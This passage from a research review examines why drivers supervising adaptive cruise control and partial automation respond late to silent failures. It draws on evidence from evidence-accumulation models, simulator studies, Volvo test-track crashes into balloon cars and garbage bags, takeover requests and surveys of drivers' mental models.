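| 300 m | 0.0006 radians per second |
| 200 m | 0.0014 radians per second |
| 137 m | 0.0030 radians per second |
| 70 m | 0.0115 radians per second |

If the driver notices the closing motion once the rate reaches 0.003 radians per second, the stopped car is 137 metres away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 70 metres, which leaves 67 metres, or about 2.1 seconds, to start braking. With a threshold of 0.006 radians per second, the driver would notice at 97 metres and have less than a second. Brake lights, hazard lights or a queue of traffic could alert the driver earlier, and a van in front could hide the stopped car until much later.

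Noticing that the gap is closing is not the same as deciding to brake. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues modelled the decision as a running total, A, which starts at zero. Leaving out random noise and a small constant, it grows like this:

rate of change of A = k × (observed looming − expected looming)

Here looming means closing speed divided by distance, which is the inverse of the time to collision. The driver brakes when A reaches 1, and k sets how much each bit of evidence counts. Adding up the discrepancies over time gives a simple rule. The driver brakes when:

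k × ln(expected gap ÷ actual gap) = 1

For drivers using ordinary cruise control, the best-fitting value of k was 4.8. With that value, a driver brakes once the actual gap has shrunk to 81% of the expected gap.

### What happens when the driver expects the car to brake

In the model, a driver using ordinary cruise control expects no looming, so any closing of the gap counts as evidence. A driver using adaptive cruise control expects some closing, because a car still gets nearer to an obstacle while braking for it. For this driver, only the difference between the expected and actual gap counts as evidence, and that difference is very small at first.

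The table applies this to the stopped car, on the assumption that evidence starts to build up 137 metres away. The second driver expects their own car to start braking there at 4 metres per second squared, which would stop it about 15 metres short. The third doesn't expect their car to brake but is less alert, so each piece of evidence counts for only a third as much (k = 1.6). All three drivers eventually brake at 7 metres per second squared.

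| Driver | Starts braking after | Gap left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not expect the car to brake | 0.8 s | 111 m | Stops with 41 m to spare |
| Expects the car to brake | 2.6 s | 57 m | Hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h |
| Does not expect it to brake, but is less alert | 2.0 s | 73 m | Stops with 3 m to spare |

This driver loses about 1.7 seconds by expecting the car to brake, which is enough to turn a comfortable stop into a serious crash. This can happen even if the driver is watching the obstacle the whole time, as some drivers were before they hit one on a test track.

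The exact figures deserve some caution because Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted the model to people following a van that they had seen slow down several times. The researchers had originally used a k of 2.7, based on experiments in which the braking surprised drivers. With that value, the first driver in the table would wait 1.4 seconds and the second 3.1 seconds, and the crash would happen at about 72 km/h.

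### Expectation or low alertness

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested two explanations for why drivers braked late, which correspond to the second and third rows of the table. Drivers may have expected the system to act, or supervising it may have made them less alert. The low-alertness model did somewhat better on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, mainly because it captured how much drivers' responses varied.

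The expectation version is still more persuasive. It predicted the average delay with the adaptive system from values fitted only to ordinary cruise control, whereas the low-alertness version needed a new value of k. The low-alertness version also predicted that the delay would shrink markedly as the van braked harder, but the experiment found no significant effect of that kind. Most drivers mentioned an expectation about the system in their own accounts. The drivers had been using adaptive cruise control for only a few minutes when it first failed, which left little time to become drowsy. However, nobody measured alertness, and both causes could operate at once.

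This complicates the claim that supervising drivers lack a good mental model. The expectation version assumes that the driver can perfectly predict how a working system would slow the car. That knowledge delays the response because it makes the early part of a failure look normal. A driver who knew nothing about adaptive cruise control would have no reason to wait. Knowing when the system will not brake is a different part of the mental model, and it helps the driver respond.

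An earlier experiment supports that distinction. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared users and non-users of adaptive cruise control. Users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect. These models also became more accurate with experience.

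*Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* supports a more general role for looming, using a simulator experiment on silent failures and records of real crashes and near-crashes. Models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models did. Because reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of the failure becomes visible, a single reaction time to silent failures is a poor number to design around.

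### More automation and later responses

If taking part in the driving helps people recover, they should cope worse when the car steers as well as controlling its speed. Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) tested this in a moving simulator in *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*. The car had a moderate, severe or complete loss of braking. Drivers coped better with semi-automated driving, in which they still steered, than with highly automated driving. The result agrees with the mental-model account, but drivers who steer also have to look at the road and keep hold of the wheel, which might also explain it.

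Where drivers look affects how well they respond to a silent failure. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) studied silent steering failures while some drivers had a visual task unrelated to driving. Those drivers responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. Responses were also slower and more variable on straight roads than in bends, where a failure becomes noticeable sooner.

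Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, separated seeing a hazard from acting on it. They tracked the eyes of 48 drivers on simulated city streets, by day and after dark. Each drove manually and also with their hands off the wheel, using a partial system that kept the car in its lane at 30 mph. In some events a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across it, while in others the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

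Drivers looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes. The only significant difference was that drivers in automated mode were about half a second quicker to spot a pedestrian who later stopped at the left-hand kerb. But when a hazard did develop, drivers acted later in automated mode. The table shows when they first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard developed.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Hands-off automation | Delay |
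|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Manual drivers often slowed or steered as a precaution. They were also more likely to react to pedestrians who never stepped out. Supervising drivers tended to wait until they had to act.

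Misplaced expectations are unlikely to explain the late responses, because the researchers had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. But they had also asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible. A manual driver can simply ease off the accelerator, whereas a supervising driver who intervenes has to switch the system off and then turn it back on. Drivers also take longer to act when their hands and feet are away from the controls. These drivers could therefore have responded late even if they understood both the street and the system well.

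Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to silent failures when their hands were on the wheel than when they were off it. A design that keeps drivers' hands on the wheel could therefore shorten response times without changing what drivers know.

### A collision course with a motorcycle

A simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and car. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and partly steered itself. In every automated trial, it failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path without warning.

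Each person drove four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in which pushing hard enough on the wheel gave the driver full control.

People using shared control responded significantly faster to the failure and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. Their reaction times were about 1.3 standard deviations shorter, a very large difference, but their minimum time to collision was only about a third of a standard deviation longer. The time to collision is the better guide, because the way the researchers measured reaction time may exaggerate the difference. They detected a response by the start of a conflict between driver and automation in one mode and by a change of authority in the other.

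The result supports the idea that drivers recover better if they keep making steering inputs, but it doesn't show that those inputs improved their mental model. Someone who is already correcting the wheel can resist a wrong turn immediately, even without understanding the automation better. The experiment had no group that steered by hand for a while and then supervised. Kessel and Wickens used that comparison to separate the effect of learning from the effect of being in control at the time.

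Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance, since they tended to report more control over the car in trials where they responded later.

### Attention over time and overrated readiness

Most of these drives are too short to show declining vigilance. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, people detected hazards about as well with partial automation as when driving by hand, but their performance fell further with automation as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones.

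A difference between the two groups could therefore appear on a long motorway drive but not in a five-minute test. Inattention explains such a decline more easily than a weak mental model does, since people do not usually understand a system less after using it for 40 minutes. The button is a limitation because pressing it doesn't require the driver to brake or to decide whether the car will cope.

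Supervising drivers may also fail to realise that they are doing worse. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment led by George Nasser at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants covered about six kilometres, with and without automation, and rated their own situation awareness. Those using automation rated theirs higher, but the car travelled further before they reacted to a hazard. This was true of both hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

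Nasser and colleagues suggest that these drivers had inaccurate mental models of the automation. That is plausible, but a high rating and a slow response don't establish it. The drivers may have been partly right about their awareness. Drivers in Lee and colleagues' study saw hazards just as early under automation, and the drivers here could look around more because they didn't have to steer. They may have wrongly assumed that seeing more of the road made them ready to act.

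### Showing drivers what the system perceives

One possible remedy is a display that shows what the car has detected. If a pedestrian is standing in the road and the display doesn't mark them, the driver can see that the system has missed them. In principle, this works even when the car can't detect its own failure and so can't give a warning.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers and augmented-reality graphics laid over the view of a simulated city. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the system had detected, another saw the system's planned path as a green line on the road, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver then met six silent failures. The hazard was visible from the start in three of them, and hidden at first by something such as a parked car in the other three. When the system failed, the hazard had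 no box around it, or the green line ran straight through it.

The displays had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in 186 of 218 recorded cases across all groups. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect through situation awareness. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no display (the average rating was 5.2). For each extra point, drivers took over about 0.16 seconds earlier. Multiplying the two figures gives a takeover about 0.1 seconds earlier, while the researchers' own path analysis estimated about 0.17 seconds. By comparison, drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

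Even this small gain is uncertain. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just taken over in time may have felt more aware because they had succeeded. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, so the experiment could measure whether people intervened but not whether they would have avoided the crash.

Drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path reported lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes. The two displays that included the planned path raised trust substantially but did not significantly improve takeovers. This is a problem in a system that can fail silently, because a driver reassured by the green line may check the road itself less often.

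Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a University of Toronto thesis, found a clearer benefit from a different kind of display, which continuously showed the automation's current reliability. Drivers took over better with it than with no display. When something on the road also hinted at the coming failure, they appeared to take over sooner and better than drivers who got a simple warning six seconds beforehand.

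A reliability display can help only if the car can detect signs of a problem. In Hopkins's experiment, the display showed a preset level before each failure, so it could work as an early warning. If a car mistakes a lorry for open road, its display may still indicate high reliability. The boxes that Wang and colleagues tested suit that case better, but the driver still has to notice a missing box while watching the road.

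## Experiments in real cars on test tracks and roads

Drivers in a real car can feel it brake and steer, and they know it can hit something. Researchers can't stage dangerous failures in traffic, so they use test tracks, soft obstacles and a safety driver. The most informative of these experiments come from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Some drivers in them drove into an obstacle even though they had been trained and had looked straight at it, sometimes with their hands on the wheel.

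### Half an hour behind a lead car

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled lead car around a rural test track, mostly at 70 km/h. The automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly, and there was no other traffic.

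After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved out of the lane to avoid an object, either an inflatable "balloon" car or a full garbage bag. The situation resembles the two fatal Ford crashes, except that drivers had an earlier chance to see the object. A follow-up analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), reports that the object came into view from a crest 11 seconds ahead and disappeared behind the lead car three seconds later. When the lead car swerved, drivers were about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the object.

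Victor and colleagues ran three experiments, giving drivers more instruction each time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief: the car can drive itself all the way, but supervise it | Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | 30 minutes of training with videos, usually in a classroom beforehand |
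| Reminders | None | To look at the road | To look at the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
| Object | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Balloon car or garbage bag |
| Car's response | Braked by itself | None | None |
| Result | 6 drivers steered away | 5 drivers crashed | 16 drivers crashed |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel. Another driver was asleep when the object appeared. The car began to brake two seconds before it would have hit the object, and only one driver steered before then. Since the car always stopped in time, the experiment can't show how many of these drivers would have crashed.

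In the later experiments, a researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders according to fixed rules. In the second experiment, a message appeared if the driver looked away for 3.4 seconds, or mostly looked away over 12 seconds. If the driver looked away for seven seconds or lapsed repeatedly, the icon turned red and the car slowed gently. In the third experiment, looking away for 3.4 seconds also set off a sound, and if the driver remained inattentive, a message appeared that the autopilot was off. Drivers in the hands-on group got a message after five seconds with their hands off the wheel and a sound after ten.

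The reminders made drivers look ahead more, as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers in the second and third experiments looked ahead 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first.

### Crashing with eyes on the object

In the second and third experiments together, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Crash rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

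| Reminders | Balloon car | Garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| To look at the road | 3 of 15 (20%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| To look at the road and hold the wheel | 5 of 15 (33%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |

In the follow-up analysis, Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so looking away at the moment of danger does not explain these crashes. Inattention may still have delayed some of the drivers. In the third experiment, about 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

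Drivers can also look at an object without noticing it. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it was visible from the crest. But they probably did see it eventually. Pipkorn's thesis, *The automation effect* (2020), reports that all drivers except one showed surprise during the event, for instance by changing their expression or sitting up.

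The training in the third experiment told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Some drivers might not have counted a car as an "object". One who crashed reasoned that the system would respond to something directly ahead, since it had braked for the lead car throughout the drive. But the same number of drivers hit the bag as hit the balloon car (8 of 30 in each case), so a misunderstanding about cars can't be the main reason for the crashes.

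A loss of steering calibration can't explain many of the crashes either. About half of the drivers who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked. Calibration could have affected the rest, but they began steering so late that even well-judged steering might not have prevented a crash.

This leaves expectation mismatch as the most direct explanation. The drivers saw the object and waited for the car to deal with it.

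### What the drivers said and when they acted

The interviews support that interpretation. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled thinking at first that the car "might handle this".

Drivers also rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of the 76 drivers as high-trust, and all 21 crashes happened in this group.

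The timing of drivers' actions shows where trust made a difference. These are median times before reaching the object:

| Action | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands reach the wheel (drivers who began with hands off) | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Starts steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Both groups noticed something at about the same time, so the delay came between noticing and acting. The simulator model of silent braking failures would predict this delay for drivers who expect the car to respond.

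A delay of 0.8 seconds matters a great deal at this stage. If a car steers with constant sideways acceleration, it moves sideways by:

sideways distance = ½ × sideways acceleration × time²

A driver who swerves firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, can move over by about 7 metres if they start 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, which is far more than necessary. Starting 1.1 seconds before allows 2.4 metres, which might just be enough, and starting half a second before allows only 50 centimetres. Real distances would be shorter because turning the wheel takes time.

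Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the object, so high trust alone was not enough to cause a crash. Those who avoided it tended to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, but the difference was not significant under the study's strict threshold. Detecting the hazard early may have given them time to correct a wrong expectation.

Drivers gave the ratings and interviews after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. A driver who has just hit a balloon car has a good reason to say that they trusted the automation. The trust question was also specific to that situation, so it was almost the same as asking whether the driver expected the car to act.

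Some drivers may have been influenced more by the test setting than by the danger. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had actively decided not to intervene. Some drivers also mentioned that this was a controlled test, in which a collision probably wouldn't be dangerous. Others were unsure what a supervisor was supposed to do. So not every crash happened because the driver wrongly predicted what the car would do.

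### Instruction against experience

Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless automated driving can override what people learn in training. This fits Bainbridge's argument that classroom knowledge has little influence without practice. But in this case the practice was misleading, because drivers never saw the car fail to detect an obstacle.

The experiments leave open the possibility that training helps, because no untrained group faced an object the car would ignore. In the closest comparison, among drivers who encountered the garbage bag and received only attention reminders, 5 of 16 crashed after reading the manual and 4 of 15 after the longer training. With groups this small, only a very large benefit from the longer training would be detectable.

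Drivers in the second experiment also met an earlier failure. After about 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The garbage bag followed 15 minutes later, and 5 of the 16 hit it. Victor and colleagues suggest that meeting one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that drivers had regained their trust by then. The way the drift ended may also have played a part. If the driver did nothing, the car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, so drivers who waited may have expected it to handle the garbage bag too.

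These experiments partly support the mental-model account. The drivers who crashed had a wrong model of what the automation would do at that moment, regardless of their training. But the error seems to have come from the automation's good record. The experiments can't show that a passive role caused it, because they had no group that drove by hand for 30 minutes and then encountered the same object.

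### Warning signs earlier in the drive

Drivers who crashed had often behaved differently long before the object appeared. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns associated with crashing:

- looking at the road ahead relatively little
- concentrating their gaze heavily on the centre of the road
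- taking a long time to look up after an attention reminder

The first two patterns seem to contradict each other, but they probably describe different drivers, one who looks around at the scenery and another who stares ahead without scanning. Low attention to the road was the most common pattern, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Predicting crashes among new drivers would be a harder test of the algorithm.

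These results bring inattention back into the explanation, because drivers who looked at the object in the final seconds may still have disengaged from the driving much earlier. The correlations fit two accounts of how this could delay their response. Trust in the car may have led drivers both to look away and to respond late, or they may have understood the traffic less well because they had watched it less.

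The finding about reminders is probably the most useful one for designers. A car with a driver-facing camera could measure how quickly the driver responds to a prompt and, as Tivesten and colleagues propose, reduce or switch off its assistance if the driver seems disengaged. Checking only that the driver's eyes point forward would miss a disengaged driver who is staring ahead.

### Whether hands on the wheel help

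In the third experiment, 30 drivers had to hold the wheel and 30 did not. Nine drivers in the hands-on group crashed, compared with seven in the other group. Of those nine, seven had their hands on the wheel before the collision. The median driver began steering 1.3 seconds before the object in the hands-on group and 1.6 seconds before it in the other group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

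Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent a crash or make drivers respond earlier. Their evidence is stronger against a large benefit than against a small one. With 30 drivers in each group, the results are compatible with a hands-on rule lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points or raising it by nearly 30.

The type of failure also matters. When a car steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel can feel the movement and resist it. Pilots who kept their hands on a moving control column noticed icing sooner, perhaps for a similar reason. But when a car fails to detect a garbage bag, it keeps driving straight, so the driver feels nothing unusual through the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers coped better with a lane drift that came without a warning if the system required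 hands on the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. Requiring hands on the wheel may therefore help with steering failures, and perhaps keep drivers from holding their phones, but do little when the car fails to detect an obstacle.

### Road cones after a takeover request

In a companion experiment by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), reported in *Automation Aftereffects*, every driver resumed control and nobody crashed. The 17 drivers, all Volvo employees, played a game on a dashboard tablet while the car seemed to drive itself, though a person in the back seat was steering. After a takeover request, they had to press two buttons on the wheel to switch off the automation. A few seconds later, the lead car changed lane and revealed a narrow path between road cones.

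The drivers took over in 2.9 seconds on average after four and a half minutes of automated driving, and in 3.5 seconds after 14 minutes. Most of the difference came from four drivers who, after the longer period, released the buttons too soon and had to try again.

It would be easy to conclude that the warning saved these drivers, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Supervised driving | Driving with a takeover request |
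|---|---|---|
| Driver's task beforehand | Watch the road | Play a game |
| Warning | None | 9–11 s before the first cone |
| Who was driving when the hazard appeared | The automation | Usually the driver |
| Hazard | Unexpected car or bag | Cones the driver had already steered through twice |
| Automated driving before the hazard | 30 minutes | 4.5 or 14 minutes |
| Drivers | 76 | 17 |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

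The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 17 drivers had a 28% risk of crashing on a single run, the chance of no crashes would be only about 0.4%. But the warning, the practice and the gentler hazard could each explain the gap.

The experiment included manual driving for comparison. Drivers began steering about 3.0 seconds before the cones when driving by hand, and 3.2 to 3.4 seconds before after automation. The manual run always came first, though, so drivers had more practice by the time they took over from the automation.

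### The same hazard, with a warning or with the driver steering

A later experiment removed several of these differences. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, again used a balloon car that appeared when the lead car swerved after 30 minutes. They randomly assigned 48 Volvo employees to three groups. Two groups could read, use a phone or do something else while the car drove, and received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the balloon car. The third group steered with adaptive cruise control on and got no warning.

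| | Request 9 s before | Request 18 s before | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Had seen the object before the lead car swerved | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Average start of steering, before the object | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the group with the late request, 11 of the 17 drivers had not reported seeing the object before the lead car swerved, yet all 17 said they understood that they had to act. By contrast, many of the supervising drivers who crashed in the earlier experiments were looking at the object but thought the car was responsible for avoiding it. Drivers in the late-request group learned from the request that they were in charge, and pressing the buttons confirmed it.

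All 15 drivers in the cruise-control group avoided the object without any warning. If their risk of hitting it had been 28%, as it was for the supervising drivers, the chance of all 15 avoiding it would have been about 0.7%. This fits the idea that people recover better if they keep doing part of the driving themselves.

Pipkorn and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that nobody expects cruise control to steer around an obstacle, so these drivers had no false expectation to overcome. They were also already steering, which was what the situation required. Only four of the 15 braked. In the simulator experiment with a van and a barrier, where swerving was not a good option, drivers using adaptive cruise control did respond late when it failed to brake. The track result therefore shows that drivers can make good use of a control they have kept, but not that they would be equally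 quick with one they have handed over to the automation.

A warning does not guarantee a quick takeover. Three drivers in the early-request group needed ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. One was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. The other two fumbled with the buttons. Pipkorn and colleagues believe that with only nine seconds' warning, all three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed.

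### Volvo employees, a balloon car and one surprise

All of these drivers worked for Volvo. They may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would, or understood driver assistance better, and it's hard to say which way this biases the results. Test leaders also sat in the back, one of them ready to act as a safety driver, which could make waiting seem less risky than it would be alone on a motorway.

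The soft targets cause a similar problem. Driving over a garbage bag is sometimes safer than swerving around it, and a balloon car doesn't look like a real one. The supervising drivers hit both equally often in the third experiment, so the harmlessness of the bag doesn't fully explain the collisions. Some drivers might still have reacted sooner to a lorry.

Researchers can properly surprise each driver only once, so the response is more realistic than in simulator experiments with dozens of failures, but each person provides very little data. With 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. That range would apply only to near-perfect automation on an empty track. A car that often wanders in its lane gives its driver more reasons to stay involved.

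The most serious gap is that the supervised experiments had no manual group. Some people might hit an object that appears three seconds ahead even when driving normally, so the 28% does not measure the harm done by automation. Results from the cruise-control drivers suggest that few would, but those drivers were in a separate experiment with different instructions.

### Steering again when conditions have changed

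Drivers may act in time but steer badly, a problem on which the Volvo results provide little evidence. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested this on a track in *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*. Drivers took back control of a real car and changed lane. If the car's speed or steering response had changed since they last drove, they steered differently and needed time to adjust.

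This result is direct evidence for the calibration explanation. The drivers knew what they had to do, so neither misplaced trust nor a failure to notice the hazard can explain the change in their steering. The result is also consistent with the simulator finding that people did not adjust to a new speed while the car was driving itself.

The cone experiment offers weaker evidence. Peak sideways acceleration was 15% to 23% higher after automation than in manual driving. But the drivers were also going about 5% faster, perhaps because they lost speed while finding the accelerator and then hurried to catch up with the lead car. On the same path, the extra speed alone would raise sideways acceleration by roughly 11%. Poor calibration and chance could each explain some of the rest. All the accelerations were well below those of an emergency swerve.

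### How real cars compare with simulators

Takeover times in real cars are broadly similar to those in simulators when the time budget is similar. Pipkorn and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 seconds in the cone experiment. Two large reviews, based mostly on simulator studies, would predict 3.2 and 3.75 seconds for a ten-second time budget. But Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the two settings directly and found that takeovers took an average of 1.4 seconds longer in a simulator than on the road.

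Drivers in real cars did not use extra warning time the way many simulator drivers do. Based on one of the reviews, nine more seconds of warning would be expected to lengthen takeover time by 2.4 seconds. In the balloon-car experiment, the average rose by only about 0.6 seconds, from 4.4 to 5.0, and even that difference was uncertain. In many simulators, drivers can leave the automation on until they need to brake or steer. In the balloon-car experiment, they had to press the buttons first and had no visible emergency to wait for.

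Simulator studies have also reported much rougher driving after a takeover. In Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment, average accelerations were two to three times as high as in manual driving, while Pipkorn and colleagues found an increase of about 1.2 times with the late request on the track, compared with cruise control. Gold and colleagues' drivers also began steering 0.9 to 1.5 seconds later than manual drivers, whereas the late request on the track delayed steering by about 0.3 seconds compared with cruise control.

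Simulators may exaggerate the effect of automation because the setting is artificial, but the timing of the hazard is probably more important. Most simulator experiments show the obstacle and issue the takeover request at the same moment. A manual driver can respond immediately, while a driver using automation first has to put down a phone and find the wheel. On the Volvo track, the request came early enough for drivers to do this before the hazard appeared. Much of the effect attributed to automation in simulators may therefore be the time drivers take to get ready. An experiment that used the same timing in both settings could show which explanation matters more.

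For silent failures, by contrast, drivers did worse on the track, where 28% crashed. Drivers almost never left the road in the simulated bends, and they failed to take over in time in about 15% of cases in the augmented-reality experiment. The real cars may not be the reason for the difference, because the simulator drivers met one failure after another, while the track drivers met an unexpected failure after the automation had driven well for half an hour.

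Evidence from public roads is limited to takeovers that the car requests. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found that all participants switched off the automation within ten seconds. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already experienced. In simulator studies, by contrast, drivers take over about one second faster the second time. Practice may matter less when nothing urgent is happening, because a driver looking at a phone has to look up however familiar the alert has become.

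## Studies of what drivers know about their systems and whether training helps

Some of the Volvo drivers crashed even though they had just spent half an hour learning what the car could not do. Either they had not absorbed the training, or they knew the car's limits but did not act on that knowledge in time. To tell which, researchers have to measure what drivers know and check whether that knowledge changes what they do. Most of this work concerns adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, so the results apply only loosely to partial automation.

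### How researchers measure a mental model

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, gave drivers a 37-question test. Twenty questions were true-or-false statements, such as the false statement that the system reacts to a cone or a tyre in the road. Fourteen covered the controls. In the last three, drivers looked at a picture of a traffic scene and predicted what the car would do and why. One picture showed the driver's car following another into a bend. A good answer was that the sensor might lose the car ahead, or detect a different one that the bend had brought directly in front.

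Other researchers interview drivers, ask them to think aloud while driving, or infer their knowledge from how they use the system, but each method captures only part of what drivers know.

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| True-or-false questions | Guessing earns half the marks, and the wording can give drivers ideas they would not have had themselves |
| Predictions from a picture | Drivers have plenty of time and know that the scene contains a problem |
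| Interviews and thinking aloud | Drivers may make up reasons afterwards, and may not be able to put everything they know into words |
| Observed behaviour | A driver may be cautious for reasons unrelated to the automation |

The biggest gap is between stating a fact about the system and using it while driving. A question about motorcycles reminds the driver that motorcycles are a problem, and the driver can take as long as necessary to answer. On the road, the same driver may have only two seconds to connect a shape in the distance with something read months ago, while the car drives on as usual. A high score therefore shows only that the driver has the knowledge.

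In the simulator experiment for his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, the psychologist Matthias Beggiato measured how drivers used their knowledge of the system. They worked on a visual side task throughout the drive, and he counted how often they completed it. A driver who expects the system to have difficulty with a situation should do less of the task before reaching it. This measures anticipation without asking any questions, although a driver might also do less because the traffic looks heavy.

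### What drivers believe before they start

Drivers have ideas about automation before they first switch it on. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines four studies: an online survey in Germany, Spain, China and the United States, a study of everyday driving followed by interviews, and two road experiments in which a hidden person drove an apparently automated car. In the resulting model, a driver's understanding depends on a "perceptual set", a readiness to notice some things and ignore others. This readiness comes from past experience, expectations and context. For instance, when a car brakes late, a driver who thinks it detects everything might attribute this to its driving style, while a sceptical driver might consider it a near miss.

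Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, looked at how such beliefs lead to mistakes. Sixteen drivers with detailed instructions spent about 45 minutes on a public road near Gothenburg in a car with a Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system. Each driver used two dashboard displays, including one the researchers had designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. With both displays, drivers skipped necessary steps, took wrong ones and mistook which system was on. The researchers concluded from observations and interviews that preconceptions were a major cause.

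The in-depth interviews took place after the drive, so the mistakes may have influenced what drivers said about their beliefs. Errors with two displays also don't show that a different display would fail. But if the researchers are right, a passive role is only part of the problem, because what people learn by watching a system depends on what they already expect to see.

### Knowing which functions are still on

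A driver's mental model must also include what the car does after the driver intervenes. When a driver using partial automation taps the brake, some cars switch off the steering assistance as well as the cruise control, while others keep steering.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, found such differences in the owner's manuals of nine brands. They then asked 838 licensed drivers who would be in control after various interventions. When asked what happens after the driver presses the brake pedal in a partially automated car, 87% said the driver would control the speed and 77% said the driver would be steering. Opinions were mixed on who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel and who steers after the driver presses the accelerator.

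The right answers to these questions depend on the car, since some cars keep steering after the driver taps the brake and others do not. A driver who wrongly expects the steering to continue faces much the same situation as after a silent steering failure, although nothing has failed. Reassuringly, more than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention in partial automation. However, these answers come from an online survey. Only 229 of the respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, and a real car's display might have corrected some of their answers.

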